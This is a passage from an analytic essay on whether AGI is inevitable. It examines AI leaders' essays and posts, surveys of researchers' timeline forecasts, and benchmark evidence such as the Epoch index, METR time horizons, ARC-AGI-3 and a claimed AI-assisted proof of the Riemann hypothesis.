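Alongside his warnings, he also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Under Barkett's own test, an acknowledgment of risk is real if it changes what the writer proposes to do.

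Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting technical progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September proposal to a driver who is heading toward a cliff in fog and slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50.

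Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If Anthropic waited its voluntary 14 days for each generation and nothing else changed, the total delay would be 84 days. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, for a total of 360 to 540 days. The proposed law could therefore provide roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for.

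In the November sequel, Amodei makes the claim of indispensability explicit. He writes that Anthropic's founding idea was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He discusses its revenue, its recruitment and the influence it gains by leading the industry. He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the size of the risk depends on what people do. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

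Commercial motives remain plausible. Quartz read the January essay partly as a positioning statement, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering before the September essay appeared. But two of Barkett's four moves, the empty acknowledgment of risk and the silence about the company, fit the later essays badly. Anthropic was still a leading AI company competing with OpenAI, so its position cannot fully explain the change in how its leader writes. The subject probably explains part of the difference, since *Machines of Loving Grace* was about benefits and the later essays were about danger.

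### Wang's denial of inevitability

Alexandr Wang's posts of November 22 and 23, 2026, are a harder case because he explicitly rejects inevitability. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes the first post at length. Wang wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". In the first of these quotations, he doesn't mention anyone building superintelligence. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, did mention the builders when he warned that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

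Wang then treats the future as open. He says society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and that avoiding one will probably require the whole industry to depart from its "default path", which implies that the path can be changed. But Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on that path. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, noticed that Wang doesn't say Meta will slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian proposed an immediate stop to training new frontier models and a negotiated deal with China.

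In the second post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, Wang said that leadership matters more than ever and that he was proud of his and Mark Zuckerberg's work on safety at Meta, including delaying its Muse model by months. Barkett hopes that companies will lose some of their authority once people see that AI's course depends on choices. But an executive can benefit from saying that the future is open as well as from saying that it is fixed. Wang accepts that AI's course depends on choices and uses this as a reason to value his own company's leaders.

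Some of Wang's critics reject his forecast altogether. Common Dreams also quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Her post is as categorical as his, and studying their wording would not show which of them is right.

As evidence, Wang pointed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said on November 20 that he had found the proof with Claude. According to Free Press Journal, it had passed several computer checks, and Scientific American had reported that independent mathematicians considered it almost certainly valid. Mathematicians can check the proof regardless of Wang's motives. But even a valid proof would not be enough to show whether plumbing and know-how are all that separate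 today's models from superintelligence.

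## What expert surveys can and cannot show

People who distrust AI executives' predictions often turn to surveys of researchers. According to Fisher and Severini, Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) and relied on surveys instead. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, if not considerably sooner, and that superintelligence might follow soon afterward.

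Fisher and Severini object that the surveys probably brought Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas back into the argument, because many respondents may already have held them. Bostrom had run the surveys himself with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The surveys had 170 respondents, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that Bostrom and Müller had organized. The two acknowledged that people who think AGI is nonsense are also less likely to fill in a questionnaire about when it will arrive.

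The research group AI Impacts has since tried to reach a broader population. In October 2023, it wrote to people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, whether or not they worked on AGI. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting a particular kind of respondent, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In the peer-reviewed version of the same title, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This makes a severe bias less likely, but it cannot show what people who didn't respond think.

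The sample may even lean toward skeptics. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey in the series, says that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the kind of venue the survey draws on. Company staff tend to expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, found the academics more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

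Company staff may know more, since they often see the best systems before anyone else. But Salvaggio (2025) points out in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that few students train for a career they think is impossible, so people who doubt AGI may never join these companies. Fisher and Severini's objection therefore applies to a company's staff at least as strongly as to a conference audience.

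### Four surveys

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions four times. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is stricter than most definitions of AGI. It defines "full automation of labor" similarly, but for every occupation instead of every task. The table shows the date by which respondents, taken together, gave each an even chance of being feasible. The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio.

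| Date of survey | Respondents | AI systems at the time | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Before the transformer | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | Before ChatGPT | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Before GPT-5 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 survey results until September 2026, the month OpenAI launched Astra. The 2042 estimate may not reflect what researchers think now, because the respondents had seen neither Astra nor GPT-5.

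The forecast date for all tasks hardly moved in the six years before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, in which researchers gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2060. A few of them had also answered in 2016, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

The forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones in both years. Those moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Many of the milestones were already close and had less room to move. Even so, researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI more than their estimates of what it could do in particular areas.

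A single year also hides a great deal of disagreement. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to them, averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If three people put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 at 90%, 50% and 10%, their average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends showing the range covering the middle half of individual forecasts.

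The survey answers are also not independent, because researchers read the same papers and see the same demonstrations. If the correlation between respondents' errors were 0.1, for example, the 1,714 answers behind the 2047 date would be only as informative as about ten independent ones, by the same formula for related measurements that applied to rival laboratories.

### All tasks or all occupations

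In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These answers are hard to reconcile as one settled view, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do a surgeon's job too. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the 69-year gap is unlikely to be due to asking different kinds of people.

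The researchers don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for machines doing every task, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job such as surgery may have brought to mind difficulties that the words "every task" did not. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would use the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

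Grace and colleagues found a second wording effect within the question about tasks. They asked half the respondents when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half what the chance would be within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. The figure of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, since nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate answers.

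People can therefore cite the same survey for 2040 to make AGI look close or for 2116 to make it look distant. AI Impacts recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. That would prevent people from choosing the more convenient date, but it would not explain why the answers differ so much.

### What the questions take for granted

For the question about tasks, respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Their answers are therefore not evidence about whether research will continue, though the assumption is a reasonable way to ask researchers about technology without also asking them to predict wars. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture has the same limit because it also assumes that research continues.

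The chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 is

P(arrival) = P(arrival | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(arrival | disruption) × P(disruption)

where the vertical bar means "given". The survey supplies only the first term on the right, 50%. Suppose the chance of avoiding a major disruption is 80%, and the chance of success despite a disruption is 10%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42%. With a 40% chance of avoiding disruption, it falls to 26%. Respondents may also have disagreed about what counts as a disruption. A world war surely does, but a treaty that limits AI research might count for some of them and not for others.

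The question about occupations had no such instruction, so fear of disruption might explain part of the gap between the two dates, but probably not all of it. Respondents gave full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037. For all tasks, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so their forecast for 2037 was somewhere in between. If it was 30%, disruption alone could explain the difference only if respondents thought a disaster for science within 14 years was at least two-thirds likely.

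Other instructions left out human choice. For each of 39 narrower abilities, Grace and colleagues asked when one of the best-funded laboratories would be able to build it within a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. But the dispute over the incentive version of the inevitability claim is about whether those who could build AGI will choose to.

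The calculation also assumes that machines will eventually do every task, because Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution, a type of curve that always rises to 100%. If a respondent thinks there is only a 40% chance that this will ever happen, the curve can only represent her doubt as a long delay. When people answered "never", the researchers entered a wait of 100 million years. This matters little for estimating a date, but it means the survey can't measure how many researchers think AI will never do every task.

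Another of its questions is more useful for judging inevitability. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much funding, researcher effort, data or algorithmic progress, or if computing costs had fallen about half as far. Respondents thought all five factors had contributed substantially, with computing costs mattering most. So many answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question, but the answers overall suggest that researchers think the timing of AI progress depends partly on what people decide to pay for.

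### Doubts about current methods

Critics of the inevitability claim also cite survey evidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) polled 475 researchers for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Salvaggio, who co-wrote the paper against making AGI the field's north-star goal, cited the results in March 2025, before GPT-5 was released, and concluded that AGI is not imminent.

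The conclusion doesn't follow, because the question was about the route, not the timing. A researcher might think that larger versions of today's models will fail and still expect someone to find a better method next year. What counts as scaling is also unclear. Some respondents may have pictured only bigger models and more data, while others may have included new training methods.

A smaller and more recent poll shows that some researchers combine these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a survey of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran from October 1 to 9, 2026, a month after Astra's launch. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, while 22.3% said that it already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years. These groups total more than the whole sample, so at least 19 respondents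 must have said both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built.

The two polls can't show whether researchers have become more confident in current methods since 2025. They asked different questions of different people, and the 52.4% comes from so few respondents that chance alone could move it by about ten points either way.

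The AAAI poll is better evidence about the claim that AGI is the field's goal. According to Salvaggio, 77% of respondents would rather prioritize AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. AGI may be the goal of the companies with the most money, but most of these researchers did not want it to be the field's first priority.

### Forecasts for 2026 and after

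The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026, when panelists had seen GPT-5 but not Astra. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

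- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. It is therefore not the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not, though people may quote it that way.

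This question bears more directly on inevitability than AI Impacts' does, since it lets respondents say that AGI may not arrive by 2100. The remaining 20% could reflect technical failure, a ban, a catastrophe or continuing disagreement about what AGI means.

Asking panelists to predict one another's opinions can also cause confusion. In an earlier round, the average expert thought that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two statements differ, because someone could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. *Introducing LEAP*, the online announcement of the panel, records that the institute corrected the wording after criticism.

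Some of the panel's short-term forecasts already look too cautious. Experts and superforecasters estimated how long a software task the best AI system could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

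In another round, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and may become harder. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

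The AI Impacts dates suggest the same habit, since the date for all tasks has moved earlier with each new survey. Forecasters who responded fully to each piece of news should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. But three revisions in one direction are only weak evidence that researchers respond too slowly, especially since the first moved the date by just one year.

These forecasting errors are a good reason not to treat 2050, or the skeptics' 76%, as reassurance that AGI is far away. They are a weaker reason to expect it soon, because a system can do well on programming tests and still lack abilities that most jobs require. Experts have also predicted progress too early, as Herbert Simon and his colleagues did with computer chess.

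The forecast for mathematics may be a more striking miss. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, and if a proof that a mathematician found with Claude counts as AI solving the problem, that forecast was about 24 years too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the institute's experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%.

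## What measurements of AI systems show about direction

Researchers' forecasts depend partly on what they have seen AI systems do, so test results may be better evidence than opinions about where AI is heading. Someone who thinks technology unfolds toward AGI would expect a system's abilities to rise together. A company that only wanted better coding would then also get better planning, writing and scientific judgment. If abilities rise separately, AI's direction depends much more on which abilities companies choose to pay for.

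### One factor from many tests

Psychologists noticed more than a century ago that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarized this pattern in a single number, the general factor. Researchers can look for a similar factor in AI systems with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between systems.

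Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding, and 30, 30, 70 and 70 on mathematics. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is about 0.89. Once both tests are on the same scale, the first principal component is the sum of a model's two scores and the second is the difference between them. The first accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, or about 95%, and the second for the other 5%. A model's first component is therefore enough to predict both of its scores fairly well.

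In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this with real scores from dozens of public language models on standard benchmarks. The first component accounted for roughly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, later found a dominant factor too. Its analyst Greg Burnham called Epoch's second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. These models were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

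A dominant factor in test scores is weaker evidence of a single path than it looks. If someone tested children aged 5 to 15 on reading, long division and the long jump, one factor would explain most of the differences in their scores, because older children do better at all three, even though reading and jumping are different abilities. Similarly, newer AI models tend to have more data, computation and development work than older ones, and companies prepare them for all the popular tests at once.

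The size of the factor also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose each score is the sum of a general part with variance G and a part specific to that test with variance S. The correlation between two tests is then G/(G + S). Across several generations of models, G might be 9 and S might be 1, so the correlation is 0.9 and the first component explains 95% of the variation in the two scores. Among this year's best models, G might be only 0.5. With the same tests, the correlation then falls to 0.33 and the share explained to 67%. A study that covers many generations therefore mostly measures how much AI has improved over time.

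### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch also combines many benchmarks into one number. It has to compare models that never took the same tests, because most tests that challenged GPT-4 are now too easy to be useful. The index assumes that a model with capability C gets this score on a test of difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value a measures how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability, C, equals the test's difficulty, D, scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so two models that took none of the same tests can still be compared through other models that share tests with each.

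GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch's index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported that it was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. He kept using an older Claude model for most of his own work. In his newsletter *AI #197* the following month, he judged the new Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

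The index can't show that capabilities form a single line, because its formula places every model on one. Nor does a point on the index represent a fixed amount of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay by Gregory Lewis (2026), argues that benchmarks can usually tell us which of two models is better, but not how much better. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Anyone who claims that AI's capabilities are growing exponentially needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts of capability, and Lewis thinks nobody has one.

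How much AI systems appear to improve depends heavily on the scale used. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, when it has only learned from a large body of text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures for its own models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The benchmark gains of that period must have come almost entirely from later stages of training, which taught models to reason through a problem before answering. Perplexity improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onward. The figures rest on a small amount of text, and different models divide text into words differently,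 but they suggest that OpenAI improved at least two separate things at different times.

### Time horizons

METR tries to solve the problem of units by measuring AI in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take over tasks that an AI system completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. A simple version is

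P(success) = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time.

The result became one of the best-known graphs in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. METR's estimates grew as follows. The last comes from a larger set of tasks than the others, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

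| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR has repeatedly warned against reading too much into the newest values. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable because people could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Harder tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists each attempt 50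 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million.

METR published an enlarged set of tasks on November 20, 2026. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that Astra could do a working week's worth of human work and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information for both figures.

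The speed of growth seems more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, who would have finished faster than others and made those tasks look shorter than they are.

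How long a task takes a person also differs from how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between the two using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens any argument that treats every doubling as the same achievement, but it doesn't make recent progress look smaller, since the later doublings were harder.

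Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the 50% standard. He wrote that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it. He also noted that software tasks are not general intelligence. By the simple formula, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon but doesn't slow its growth if the shape of the curve stays the same, because the 99% horizon then doubles whenever the 50% horizon does.

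### Real research work

METR's longest tasks still have clear instructions and, in most cases, an answer that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the work that researchers there actually give the company's agents. It estimates that from March to October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at a time when METR's test put Astra's 50% horizon at about a week.

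The agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this kind of data with the forecasts. By his adjusted estimate, agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. A common rule of thumb, that horizons double with every five points on the Epoch index, predicts lengths 33 and 41 times greater.

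Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to the task, and an expert who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four, which probably reflects the vague instructions and awkward software of real work. How much the gap matters depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI were improving as fast on real work as on the benchmark, its performance on real work would lag by about a year and a half. Naam argues that progress on real work is much slower, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less from June to October than the forecasts implied. His estimate covers only a few months at one company and depends on adjustments for flawed tasks, but it is the most direct evidence available on how well test results carry over to research.

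Models are also weak where success is a matter of judgment. For its November update, METR asked them to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. According to Mowshowitz, scores on Anthropic's benchmark for taste in AI safety research have fallen over time, with a shortcut removed. Some OpenAI models now score below chance. A model that couldn't do the task would score at about chance, so these models may consistently disagree with whoever wrote the answers. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that the test partly measures a research philosophy.

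He also thinks that AI has barely become more persuasive in 2026, partly because companies are trying to avoid that. If he is right, the unevenness depends both on which problems are hard for machines and on which abilities companies choose to hold back.

### Benchmarks that claim to measure everything

Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued against reading direction from test scores before these results appeared, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. After several rooms of objects, he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

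Raji and colleagues argued that researchers had treated tests such as ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, as if they measured vision in general. No finite set of examples can do that. The choice of photographs and labels reflects a particular purpose and culture. A high score shows that a model can label those kinds of photographs. To conclude that it can see as people do, a researcher would need a theory of what seeing involves and evidence that the test covers it. The same objection applies to an average of 40 benchmarks if all of them leave out the same things, such as caring for a patient or noticing that a project is pointless.

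AI companies also use standard evaluations to train and improve their models, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The article describes a test that OpenAI built around errands such as planning meals or finding a kindergarten, after surveying about 4,000 people. GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and Astra scored 80%. The test is a sensible reply to Raji because it starts from what people want done rather than from intelligence in general. But a company with such a test can improve its models on exactly those errands, and the score may then rise faster than the models' usefulness for other errands.

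Gains in mathematics show how strongly training affects what AI systems get better at. About five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, close to the 60% scored by a group of children aged 9 to 12. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* attributes the enormous gains since then to companies' use of mathematics in training. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so a computer can mark millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three of the measures it examined. These are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where AI companies have tried to improve their systems and a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

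These findings count against the idea that all abilities rise together. A believer in the inner-logic version can correctly reply that companies did not decide that mathematics should be easy to check. But that fact supports predicting, instead of AGI, machines that become superhuman at checkable work and remain uneven at everything else.

### Tasks that nobody had trained for

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, designed the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI models can solve new kinds of problem or only ones like those in their training. It consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. People can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000.

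Such a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that passes the model the state of the game, sends back its moves and stores what it has done so far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved when the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair comparison with other models and has said that it does not claim Astra is AGI.

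The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months is still hard to explain as memorization, because Astra had to solve games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. But the format had been public since March, so developers could have trained on similar games of their own. If they did, the result would be evidence that companies can quickly train models to do a new kind of task once someone has defined it. That ability is commercially important but less general than the benchmark's name suggests.

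The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence against memorization, since nobody had a proof for Claude to copy. Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts must still check whether the code states the right problem and relies on no hidden assumptions. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

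The day after the release, Lean's developer and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that there was still no version people could read. Alpöge said that a written proof would run to about 60,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. The theorem is very probably proved, but few if any people understand why it is true.

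It is less clear how much of the discovery was Claude's. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work toward a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* quotes Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, who doubted that any human was about to find this proof. But on the same day, Alessandro Masullo released his own incomplete proof, the product of nearly 12 years of work without AI, which his former doctoral adviser considered credible. If Masullo's approach succeeds, it will seem less likely that only a machine could have reached the result.

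The proof shows that an AI system can help produce something entirely new, which refutes the simplest form of the objection about training toward tests. The proof is also the most extreme example of checkable work. Claude contributed to perhaps the most famous proof in mathematics in the same month that METR's staff rejected every evaluation the models had designed.

### Whether models come to represent the world alike

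Some researchers have looked for a common direction in models' internal representations instead of their scores. A neural network represents each image or sentence as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for inputs it treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their internal representations converge on the same picture of reality.

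Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by finding the nearest neighbors of each item in a collection and measuring how many were the same in both models. If a photograph of a dog has ten nearest neighbors in each model and three of them are the same, the overlap is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that were good at more tasks resembled one another more closely. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images. But the overlap between the two kinds was still low, at about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers said they didn't know whether to regard this as strong agreement.

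Later tests have given the idea partial support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without any matching pairs, which would hardly be possible if the two had nothing in common. In a 2026 paper that proposed an "Aristotelian" alternative, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that some similarity scores rise with the size of a network even without any real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

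This evidence is more relevant to how AI develops than to where that development leads. If different designs learn similar representations, researchers' choice of design may matter less, which would support the inner-logic version of the claim. But most of these models learned from overlapping collections of internet data, which partly explains the similarity. The similarity also doesn't show what people will do with the models.

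### Extending the curve

A rising measurement leads to AGI only if it keeps rising. The growth of many technologies follows a logistic curve, the S-shape that Kurzweil grants for any single technology:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

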